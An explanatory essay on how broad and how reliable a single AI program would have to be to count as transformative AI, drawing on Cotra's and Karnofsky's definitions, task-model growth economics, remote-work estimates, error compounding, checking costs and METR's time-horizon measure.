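# Transformative AI as a single program: how broad and how good it would have to be

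## What a transformative single program would be

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the many forms it could take is a single computer program, trained once and then run in a great many copies, each doing its own piece of intellectual work whose materials and results can pass through a computer. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined this form precisely in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, and used it as a stand-in for transformative AI in general. Whether the idea is realistic depends on how many kinds of work the program would have to do and how well, how much it would cost to train and run, and how quickly an economy could make use of it.

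### Training, weights and copies

A modern AI program consists mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest programs have hundreds of billions of them or more. Computers, not programmers, set the weights through training. They run the program on an enormous number of examples and practice tasks, measure how far each answer falls short, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the answer better. Training is slow and expensive, but it only has to happen once per version. A company can then load the file of weights onto as many chips as it can pay for, and each running copy has all the skills that training produced. Educating a tax lawyer, by contrast, takes more than twenty years and has to be repeated for each new lawyer.

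Ordinary software around the weights lets the model search the web, run code and keep notes. It makes sense to count the weights and this software together as one program.

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human player but can't answer a customer's letter. A broad program uses the same weights for many unrelated tasks. Cotra's example in 2021 was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that RAND, an American policy research institute, bases two separate economic scenarios on it: an "Agent World" in which general AI may emerge, and a "Tool World" of specialised systems that make people more productive.

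### A definition by effects

Open Philanthropy adopted the term "transformative AI" when it was deciding whether to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings on "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted to pick out the cases that would matter most to the world without first settling whether a machine could be conscious or have emotions.

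The older terms all compare the machine with a person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Karnofsky thought any of these would probably be transformative, but he also wanted to include an AI that was very good at a few tasks that mattered enough, even if it was very bad at everything else. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them.

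Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgment, he added a longer definition with three alternatives, any one of which would do:

- AI could fulfil all the functions of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition.
- AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
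- An AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main cause.

The year in the jobs test matters because, if the test tracked current jobs, the target would move whenever automation pushed people into new work. None of the alternatives requires a single program. A thousand separate systems that together did half of the world's paid work would also pass.

### How large a change, and how fast

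Cotra put a number on "comparable" when she told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that she counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. An economy that doubles in T years grows each year by 2^(1/T) − 1, which is 2.8% for T = 25 and 32% for T = 2.5. The second rate is slightly more than ten times the first because growth compounds within the year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives her test as roughly 20–30% a year, so the exact figure should be treated as approximate. Over a decade, the world economy would grow by about a third at 2.8% a year, and to sixteen times its original size at 32%.

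In the written version of the test, the tenfold speed-up is what would happen if people used the software wherever doing so was profitable. The test therefore concerns what the software could do to the economy, so a transformative program would still count as transformative if a government banned it.

The historical Industrial Revolution was much slower than this. According to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development*, British output per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Broadberry calls even the later rate "not particularly fast". Growth per head hardly accelerated in the early decades. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts put it at 0.31% a year for 1700–60 and 0.35% for 1780–1801, in estimates that appear in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. Growth in total output rose more, from 0.69% to 1.32% a year, because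 the population was also growing faster.

| Economy | Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Britain per head, 1086–1700 (Broadberry) | 0.13% | about 530 years |
| Britain per head, 1700–1870 (Broadberry) | 0.48% | about 145 years |
| World total, recent | 2.8% | 25 years |
| World total, Cotra's test | 32% | 2.5 years |

The British rows are per person and the world rows are totals, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Britain's growth per person rose a little less than fourfold. If today's world growth rose by the same factor, it would reach roughly 10% a year, which would astonish most economists but still fall far short of Cotra's test.

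The Industrial Revolution was exceptional because of how far the change eventually went. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition of transformative AI imagined something much too small, partly because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more in the transition after the Industrial Revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy also allows for a long delay between cause and effect. By 1810 the transformation may already have been more or less inevitable, although most of it was still to come.

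A change can therefore match the Industrial Revolution in total size without matching the speed Cotra specifies, and writers tend to conflate the two. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), for instance, credits Karnofsky with a definition in which the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did, but neither of his two definitions contains that condition.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) compares four definitions of "transformative AI", including Karnofsky's, and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. It proposes splitting the term into three levels, all involving change that is irreversible in practice. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain transformative AI would change most aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would shift the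 basic measures of human progress, and only this level is on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The levels make it easier to see when two people mean different things by the term, but they don't specify how large the shift in those measures has to be.

One critic, replying online to Karnofsky's later essays, pointed out that because of that omission, ordinary software has already been transformative on one reading of "comparable". The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, but it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, which would have been impossible without software. The critic also thought that the growth test excludes too much, since AI could remake society over 150 years while output grew by only 1% a year. Karnofsky agreed that the term was too vague to give to professional forecasters, but he kept it because he knew of no better way to point to something he considered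 important.

Both complaints seem partly right, and they limit the growth test's usefulness. If AI pushed world growth to 32% a year, hardly anyone would dispute that the change was on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If it pushed growth to 8%, it would clearly fail the test, though historians might reasonably judge the change to be on that scale.

The choice of definition matters more now that forecasts have shortened. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warned in 2026 that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast. She proposes thresholds based on how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped working. In every major sector the loss has always been total, since even machines like combine harvesters need people to bring in a harvest. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when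 the loss first falls below 100%, "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. These thresholds are more precise than "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", but Cotra points out that the first could pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand a whole sector over to machines that were only just adequate.

### One program as a stand-in

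If transformative AI is defined by its effects, any sort of AI with a large enough impact qualifies, so a forecaster has no particular system whose cost can be estimated. Cotra therefore chose a specific one, a single trained model which, "replicated everywhere, used everywhere", would be general enough to set off the transition. She calls it a "transformative model", and together with its supporting software it is a transformative program. Her forecast uses the date when some developer could afford the computing power to train such a model as a proxy for the date of transformative AI.

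She illustrated such a program with a virtual worker, which she called a "virtual human". It could do the range of remote work that a human employee can do, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. In the conversation with Filan, she describes this benchmark as "sufficient if not quite necessary". A real transformative program could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps at others, and she thought it could be somewhat less capable than a person overall. She did not think it could fall far short of people on many dimensions at once and still transform the economy of that time.

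The benchmark is useful for making estimates because human brains already do this range of work. A guess at the brain's computing power gives a starting point for the size of the program, even if the resulting range of training costs is enormous. Cotra and her colleagues believed that a virtual worker, copied widely, would make the economy grow ten times faster, but this is a separate economic claim that doesn't follow from the cost model. Someone could accept every number in the model and still doubt the 32%. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a summary of her report whose author suspects that she would have used the same brain-based estimates under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI.

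Cotra left open whether transformative AI would arrive as one program. Open Philanthropy had worded its definition to allow for either a single unified system or something more scattered, like the many inventions of the Industrial Revolution. She told Filan that her colleagues often pictured either one model or a cluster of models with roughly similar designs. History gives some support to the scattered version. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced radical change alone, and they think that clusters of technologies did it, possibly together with other social factors. However, they also write in the same paper that steam power seems at least to have started the Industrial Revolution. It is hard to say how much this history counts against a single program, because one set of weights that translates contracts, writes code and reads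 medical scans is one technology to the company that trained it but several to everyone else.

Cotra's choice to model a single program affects how to read her forecast. Suppose the computing power for a transformative program becomes affordable in 2050, which was roughly her median in 2020. A collection of specialised models combined with ordinary programming might transform the economy before then. Drexler's proposal for many separate AI services is a well-known version of this idea. In that case 2050 is too late, and the date for the single program is an upper bound on when transformative AI arrives. Epoch AI calls it a "soft upper bound" because it considers training one giant model an unusually brute-force way to get there.

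But the date could also be too early, because a developer who could afford the computing power might still lack suitable data or environments to train the program in. This makes 2050 a lower bound on when anyone could finish the program by this route. Both bounds are loose. A cheaper training method would invalidate the lower one, and the upper one fails if training a single big model doesn't work. Karnofsky defended the method on similar terms in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard people point out.

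### What "feasible" can mean

People who disagree about whether a transformative program is feasible are often disagreeing about different claims.

The least demanding claim is that such a program can exist. Cotra's framework uses the human brain as a proof of concept, because it is a physical object of modest size that already does the whole range of human intellectual work. The brain is good evidence that some machine could do the same, but much weaker evidence that present training methods would find the right weights, since evolution built it by a very different process over hundreds of millions of years.

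The program would also have to be affordable. The developer pays to train it once, and then somebody pays for every hour that each copy runs. A program that cost several years of the world's output to train would be possible in principle but would never get built. One that cost ten times a human wage to run might still be worth using for a few purposes, but it would fail Karnofsky's jobs test, which requires costs in the same range as hiring people, and it wouldn't be a virtual worker in Cotra's sense.

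The strongest claim is that the program would actually have the economic effect. Even if a program existed, cost little and did excellent work, growth could stay far below 32% because laws restrict its use, firms are slow to reorganise around it, or the remaining work requires manual labour. Cotra made a similar distinction between ability and use in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She proposed another milestone, a population of AI systems that, together with its chips, power supply and robots, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She noted that AI systems might have all the skills for this and still not reach the milestone if people were still building and maintaining the power plants themselves. She doubts that such a gap would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and already trying to automate its own work as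 fast as it can. The growth test covers the whole world economy, most of which is more heavily regulated and is not trying to automate as quickly.

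## How much of the economy's work it would have to cover

Most products need several kinds of work. A new house takes drawings, a building permit and a mortgage, as well as months of digging, bricklaying and wiring. A program that did all the paperwork for free would make houses cheaper, but someone would still have to build them. How much such a program could add to total output depends on the share of work it covers and on how far cheap paperwork can make up for a shortage of builders.

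### The task model and its ceiling

Economists usually approach this question with a task model, which treats total output as the joint result of many tasks that people or machines can do. The most important number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers raise their relative use of it by about s%. The share of their money they spend on the cheaper task therefore falls if s is below 1 and rises if s is above 1.

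Automation can make an industry more or less important to the economy. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* gives an example of each. Farming accounted for most of the output of many pre-industrial societies, but it shrank to 1–2% of the American economy as machines made food cheap. British textile making grew in importance when powered looms and spinning machines made it more efficient.

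Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put s, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1 for the economy as a whole. They call the result a "weak link" production function because the scarcest tasks limit the total, however plentiful the others become. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when one rubber seal failed, despite the quality of every other part. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this example from the economist Charles Jones.

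With s below 1 there is a ceiling on what free tasks can do, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose there are a great many equally important tasks, and let x be the amount of each that gets done. Output Y is a kind of average of all the x's:

Y = [average of x^(−(1−s)/s)]^(−s/(1−s))

At s = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, so Y is the harmonic mean of the x's, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Before automation, workers divide evenly among the tasks, every x is 1, and so is Y. If a share f of the tasks becomes practically free, their x's grow without limit and their reciprocals shrink to zero. Only the other tasks, a share 1 − f, then add to the average of the reciprocals.

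The rest depends on the workers who used to do the free tasks. If they can't do anything else, each remaining x stays at 1, the reciprocals average 1 − f, and output rises to 1/(1 − f). If they can move, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, each remaining x rises to 1/(1 − f), and output rises by that factor a second time. For any s below 1, the ceilings are:

- (1 − f)^(−s/(1−s)) if the workers stay put
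- (1 − f)^(−1/(1−s)) if they move to the remaining tasks

| Share of tasks that becomes free | s = 0.3, workers stay | s = 0.3, workers move | s = 0.5, workers stay | s = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Published estimates differ partly because they make different assumptions about whether workers can move between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let workers move and get a hundredfold rise in output with 10% of tasks left and s = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, hold everything else fixed in their simplest exercise and get far smaller gains. But even at s = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output could rise 27-fold with 10% of tasks left if workers could move.

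These are one-off gains. A factor of 4 would sustain the 32% a year of Cotra's growth test for five years, and then the growth would stop. Erdil and Besiroglu call this a level effect rather than a lasting growth effect, and note that the same gain spread over several decades might never produce a year of explosive growth. For wider coverage alone to sustain 32% growth, with s = 0.5 and mobile workers, the share of tasks that still needs people would have to halve every five years. Otherwise, new ideas would have to keep raising productivity in the tasks people still do.

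Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate. Machines eventually do nearly all the tasks, but workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The simple formula counts only workers, and its biggest omission is capital. A builder also needs scaffolding, a cement mixer and a plot of land. If millions of former office workers moved to building sites with no extra equipment, each would add little.

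To estimate the effect roughly, suppose workers receive two thirds of national income, half of it for intellectual work, and the owners of machines, buildings and land receive the rest. Suppose also that intellectual work becomes free, and that everyone who did it switches to other jobs and does them equally well. At s = 0.5, the formula with workers alone gives a ceiling of 4, but if the stock of capital stays the same, the ceiling is only 2. It rises back towards 4 as people invest the extra output in more machines and buildings, but this takes years, and they can't make more land.

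Copies of a program are also not entirely free, because they run on chips, which are capital. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far too few to supply abundant labour for every task. They add that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Aghion and colleagues derive a related condition: automating more tasks raises output only while there is more capital available for each automated task than labour for each of the rest, because each newly automated task takes some of a limited stock of machines away from the others.

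The model also fixes the list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti defend this by treating "enter data into a spreadsheet" as a new procedure for an old task rather than a new task. Their technical reason is that when tasks substitute poorly for one another, adding a new one can lower output, because it is another potential bottleneck. Fixing the list keeps the model manageable, but it rules out by assumption the possibility that cheap intellectual work leads people to want things nobody now produces.

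### How much work can pass through a computer

The best-known estimate of f for all intellectual work dates from the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 American occupations to exclude every occupation that met any one of a list of conditions, such as most of its workers being outdoors every day or handling objects being a very important part of the job. The remaining jobs made up 37% of the total and, because they pay better than average, 46% of all wages.

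The wage figure suits the task model better because it weights work by its value. It is also a generous estimate, because the test excludes only jobs that people clearly can't do from home. 98% of teachers pass, and without them the 37% figure would drop by about six points. All computing jobs and 97% of legal jobs pass. Only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners do, and no construction jobs.

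Counting tasks instead of whole jobs shows that much of the work a program could take over is in jobs that also involve physical work, such as a nurse writing up notes or an electrician pricing a job. Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label every task in the same occupational database, and it labelled about 34% of them as remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote.

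Much of the movement of workers could happen without anyone changing jobs, which makes the higher of the two ceilings more realistic than it first appears. Retraining a tax lawyer as an electrician would take years, but a nurse who no longer has to write up notes can spend that hour with patients the same afternoon. The 34% figure is rougher than the wage figure because it gives trivial and central tasks equal weight.

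In 2026 Jones and Tonetti assumed that half of labour income, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that a remote worker with a computer could do. This is reasonable for the United States, where Dingel and Neiman found that jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of wages. Since workers receive about two thirds of GDP, that comes to 31% of GDP. The assumption is probably too high for the world. Dingel and Neiman found that fewer than a quarter of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done from home, and that in countries with less than a third of American income per head, the share of such jobs may be only half that of the United States.

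A program that did all intellectual work perfectly would cover roughly a third to a half of what American workers do, measured by pay. With that share at 46% and s = 0.5, the labour-only ceilings are 1.9 and 3.4 times the starting level. Growth of 32% a year would reach even the higher ceiling in less than five years.

The remaining work is mostly physical. Jobs were most often ruled out because people in them spend most of their time walking or running, or wearing protective equipment. Dealing directly with the public is another barrier. It was the most common reason among occupations that failed on a single condition, which together account for 14% of employment. A program with a voice and a screen could do some of that work, if customers accepted it. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to need people for several decades, and the list includes jobs that need little strength, such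 as negotiating a delicate business deal and running a kindergarten class, as well as rewiring a renovated building.

### Whether cheap intellectual work can replace the rest

These ceilings exist only if s is below 1. If s were 1 or above, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite, which Jones and Tonetti take as a sign that s must be below 1. Their preferred value of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers. One survey of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard such figures as upper limits on s, because replacing workers with machines partly involves moving whole tasks from workers to machines, which is easier than doing without a task.

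They also point to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. One would expect this with s below 1, because computing became so cheap that its total value shrank relative to everything else. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone in 1970, told how cheap computing would become, would have guessed that the American economy would just keep growing at 2% a year.

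The history of computers is good evidence about s, the speedup on the tasks a program covers, but much weaker evidence about f, the share of the economy's work it covers. For most of that history, computers got faster at tasks that already had software, and the list of those tasks grew slowly, whereas a transformative program would add tasks to the list.

Epoch AI, by contrast, thinks s between remote and in-person work is probably well above 1. In the spring of 2020, roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, and GDP fell by 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had feared. Fitting the model to these data gave an s of about 13, an estimate Epoch AI itself treats with great suspicion. A second argument is based on 682 published estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most lie between 1 and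 3, and a correction for selective publication suggests a value of about 4.

Epoch AI then multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half the displaced people moved to other work. With s = 10, GDP grew more than tenfold. With s = 0.5, which the article calls a pessimistic lower bound, it roughly doubled. That is about what the ceiling formula gives for f = 0.34, which limits GDP to 1.5 times its starting level if nobody moves and 2.3 times if everyone does.

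Neither argument for a high s is convincing. Accountants who began working from home in April 2020 were still doing accounts. That the economy coped shows that accounting doesn't need an office, but it is no evidence that extra accounting can replace bricklaying. Epoch AI partly concedes this, saying that the drop may have been small simply because a lot of work can be done remotely. The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers have a similar problem, because a graduate can usually take over a non-graduate's tasks if necessary, unlike a program without hands.

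CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, a column based on Dingel and Neiman's results, warns against treating the share of jobs that can be done at home as a share of output, because home-based and in-person jobs probably depend on each other.

The value of s may not be constant. At first, cheap intellectual work could replace a good deal of physical work. Better routes save driving, better designs save concrete, and a video consultation saves a journey. Once firms have used up those savings, even a thousand times more route planning won't get any more parcels delivered. In that case s would start high and fall, so estimates based on small changes would exaggerate the effect of a huge one. Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), uses one fixed parameter for how human and AI labour combine, though according to its documentation the real pattern is likely to be much richer and to change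 over time.

For changes this large, it seems safer to assume that s is below 1, though the case for a value as low as 0.3 is much weaker. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

### Work that growth can do without

In the models so far, every task is essential. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people had to keep doing 5% of tasks forever, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

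In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) drops the assumption that all work is essential. He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, to grow without limit too. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, logistics, science and national security. His examples of supplementary work include the arts, hospitality, customer support, design, the work of judges and, probably, that of academic economists.

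He then supposes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks. If only people did one of them, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but a fixed amount of something it needs in order to grow, so it would be worth moving some computing power to that task. Once all the bottlenecks are automated, output grows as fast as computing power, even if people still do a lot of supplementary work.

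The effect of the missing 5% therefore depends on which work it includes. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include professional sport and rewiring old buildings. In Restrepo's scheme, sport looks supplementary, so the economy could keep growing even if only people did it. Rewiring is part of maintaining infrastructure, and an economy that could never automate it would eventually stall.

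The distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work gives only limited support to the idea that a purely intellectual program would be enough. Many of the bottlenecks are physical, while several of the supplementary examples, such as design, literature and customer support, are work that a program could do on a computer. Restrepo avoids this problem by counting energy and computing power as one resource and by assuming that computers can control whatever machinery a task needs, an assumption that a program limited to intellectual work doesn't satisfy.

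He treats human contact in a similar way. If patients prefer a human therapist, he argues, a system with enough computing power could make up for it by knowing the patient perfectly and being available at any hour, and any remaining preference would only raise the cost of automating the job. This argument is plausible for medical diagnosis, where most people would want the most accurate answer, but less plausible where the customer is paying for another person's attention.

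Restrepo's definitions and Cotra's growth test also differ in time scale. Restrepo's definitions concern growth without limit, and he says that which work counts as supplementary will depend on future tastes and problems. Supplementary work can still hold back output for ten or twenty years while firms and customers learn to manage with less of it, and Cotra's test covers that period.

### The unbalanced program

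The uneven program that Cotra allowed for might prove theorems better than any mathematician but fail to keep a project on course for a month. The task model helps identify which gaps in its abilities matter.

A program's average performance across tasks can be a misleading guide to how much it would raise output. Suppose an economy has s = 0.5. A program that increases the amount of every task done tenfold also raises output tenfold. A program that makes half of the tasks free but can't do the others at all raises output at most fourfold. The second program would have the higher average score on any test because it is infinitely better at half of the tasks, even though it adds less to output.

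When a person can fill the gap, how much it matters depends on how much of that person's time each copy needs. If a copy needs one minute of help in every ten hours of work, one helper can support 600 copies, and the gap hardly matters. If it needs six minutes in every hour, one helper can support only ten. Adding more copies won't raise this limit, and neither will making them faster at everything else, because they would just need help sooner.

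The calculation assumes that the helper can deal with the gap separately. A person can sign a form or make a phone call without knowing much about the rest of the job. But to make a sensible choice about a company's strategy, they may first have to read most of what the program has read, and then a gap that looks like 2% of the work can take up half of the time saved. In Jones's example of a gap at the worst possible point, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

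A program can close some gaps by using a strength in place of an ability it lacks. For example, a program that remembers last week's discussion poorly can reread the entire record in seconds. So s is high between remembering and rereading, even if it is low between paperwork and bricklaying. A gap in supplementary work reduces output today but doesn't limit growth in the long run.

The gain is limited by work that the program can neither do nor make unnecessary, that the economy needs more of as it grows, and that takes a lot of time from people who are in short supply. For a purely intellectual program, the largest category of such work is physical. With s = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all cognitive work, a third of GDP, would raise output by 18% if nothing else changed. That equals about seven months of growth at 32% a year. The gain would be 50% at s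 = 0.5, and output would be 3.4 times as large at s = 0.75.

### One task done perfectly

By the same arithmetic, a system that does a single task would raise GDP much less. Jones and Tonetti suppose that all software, which they put at about 2% of American GDP, becomes infinitely productive. At s = 0.5 GDP rises by 2%, which is less than a month's growth at the 32% rate. At s = 0.75 it rises by 6%. Their 2% share may well be too low, since many programmers work for banks, hospitals and other firms outside the software industry, but tripling it would still raise GDP by only about 6% at s = 0.5.

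For small shares, the gain is roughly s/(1 − s) times the task's share of GDP. A good system already achieves most of this gain, so perfecting it adds little. For example, a perfect chess engine is worth about as much to the economy as an excellent one. The main exception is a task whose output makes all other tasks more productive. Research is the obvious candidate and needs separate treatment.

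Automating a task raises output far more when machines already do most of the others. With s = 0.5 and workers who don't move to other tasks, freeing the first 2% of tasks raises output by 2%. If 90% of tasks are already free, freeing another 2% of all tasks raises output by 25%, from 10 times the original level to 12.5 times.

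## How well it would have to do each task

How much a program saves on a task depends on how well it does the task. In the task model, a task becomes nearly free as soon as a program can do it. But if a program drafts a sound contract four times out of five, contracts aren't free, because somebody still has to find the bad one. Quality also has several parts, and a program can fall short on one while doing well on the others.

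How good the program's work must be depends on the job. A rough translation of a hotel review is nearly as useful as a polished one, while a structural calculation for a bridge is useless unless it is right. Programs in late 2026 still fall short of the standard for some ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

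Reliability is how often the program meets the standard, and how reliable it must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A program that proposes product names is good enough if one suggestion in twenty is good, but a program that pays invoices would be unusable if it got one account number in twenty wrong. Long tasks are harder than short ones because early decisions constrain later ones. It also helps if the program can detect its own mistakes, since otherwise someone else has to check its work.

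Speed and price are usually the easiest thresholds to meet. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that programs are typically several times faster than skilled people on the software tasks the programs complete. But the full price includes finding and repairing failures, which can cost many times as much as running the program.

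### How errors compound

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any one of them ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the job succeeds about 90% of the time. But at that same 99.9%, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. To do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success, a program needs an error rate per step about ten times lower.

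This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are final. If the program notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes as it goes, an error rate of 1% a step has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time again. People finish month-long projects this way, making plenty of mistakes and fixing most of them. Recovery doesn't help when a step is irreversible, such as a payment to the wrong company, or when the mistake shows up only after the work is finished.

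The arithmetic also assumes that mistakes are independent, but METR found that they often aren't. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits what a developer can gain by running the program again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 97% of tasks. With METR's pattern, and assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, the figure would be only about 66%. Someone would also have to work out which attempts had succeeded.

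### What delegation costs

Suppose a person charges $400 for a task. An attempt by the program costs $10 and a check of its work costs $100. The program succeeds 80% of the time. If the check catches a failure, a person redoes the task for $400, and if the check misses one, the damage is $5,000. When checks catch a share c of the failures, the expected cost is:

10 + 100 + 0.2 × [400c + 5,000(1 − c)]

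If checks catch 90% of failures, this comes to $282, well below the cost of hiring a person. If they catch only half, it comes to $650, and the firm should hire the person. The two options cost the same when checks catch about 77% of failures.

If checks caught only half of the failures, the program would have to succeed about 94% of the time to bring the cost back down to $282. With the better checks, lowering the price of a check from $100 to $10 would save the firm $90, slightly more than the $86 it would save if the program failed half as often. The price and accuracy of checks can therefore matter more than how often the program succeeds.

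The example favors people because it assumes they never fail. If 5% of a person's results contained a $5,000 mistake that nobody caught, the person would cost $650 a task, including those mistakes. The program would cost $327 with good checks and $675 with poor ones, so even with poor checks it would cost only slightly more than the person.

Human time limits the gain too. If a person does the checking at the same hourly rate, each check takes a quarter as long as the task. Redoing the caught failures adds another 18%, so the tasks still take 43% of the human time they took before. Output per person can rise at most 2.3-fold, even if the program is instant and free. Growth of 32% a year for ten years would raise output about sixteenfold. For the same number of people to achieve that on these tasks, checking and redoing together could take no more than about 6% of the original time.

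Programming is some of the easiest work to check, since programmers can run code against a set of tests in seconds. Mathematicians can use software that verifies a proof line by line, and bookkeepers can see whether two sets of figures agree. But a lawyer may not learn for years that a clause was badly drafted, and a manager may never learn whether the other candidate would have been a better hire. Easy checks also make training easier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects recent gains in coding and mathematics with automatic checking, which is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

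Even in these occupations, an automatic check covers only part of what people want. METR found that programs did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, found something similar in projects he ran on Claude Fable 5.2 (EconoTimes, *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, 2026). AIs acting as critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but Mollick had to judge for himself whether the result was too long, repetitive or dull.

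### Whether the program knows when it is wrong

A program's work would be easiest to check if the program reported its own failures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

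A model with a high guessing rate can still be right most of the time. If it can answer 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, it gives a wrong answer at most 6% of the time. But the guessing rate greatly affects the cost of delegating work. Suppose the firm in the earlier example didn't pay for a separate check and relied on the program to report its own failures. If the program left 5% of them unreported, the expected cost would be $136 a task, less than half the cost with a good human check. If it left 60% unreported, the expected cost would be $642 a task.

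A low guessing rate on factual questions may not carry over to longer work, because it is easier to notice that one doesn't know a date than that a fifty-page analysis rests on a bad assumption. METR (2026) saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. A program that has picked the wrong goal may not detect a problem to report.

### METR's time horizon

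METR has the best-known measure of the length of tasks that programs can handle. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long the successful attempts take. Programs then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each program, METR fits a curve that relates the program's chance of success to the time humans took. The program's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

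The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task would take a person, so a program with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. Each task also has to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, however long the whole set would take a person.

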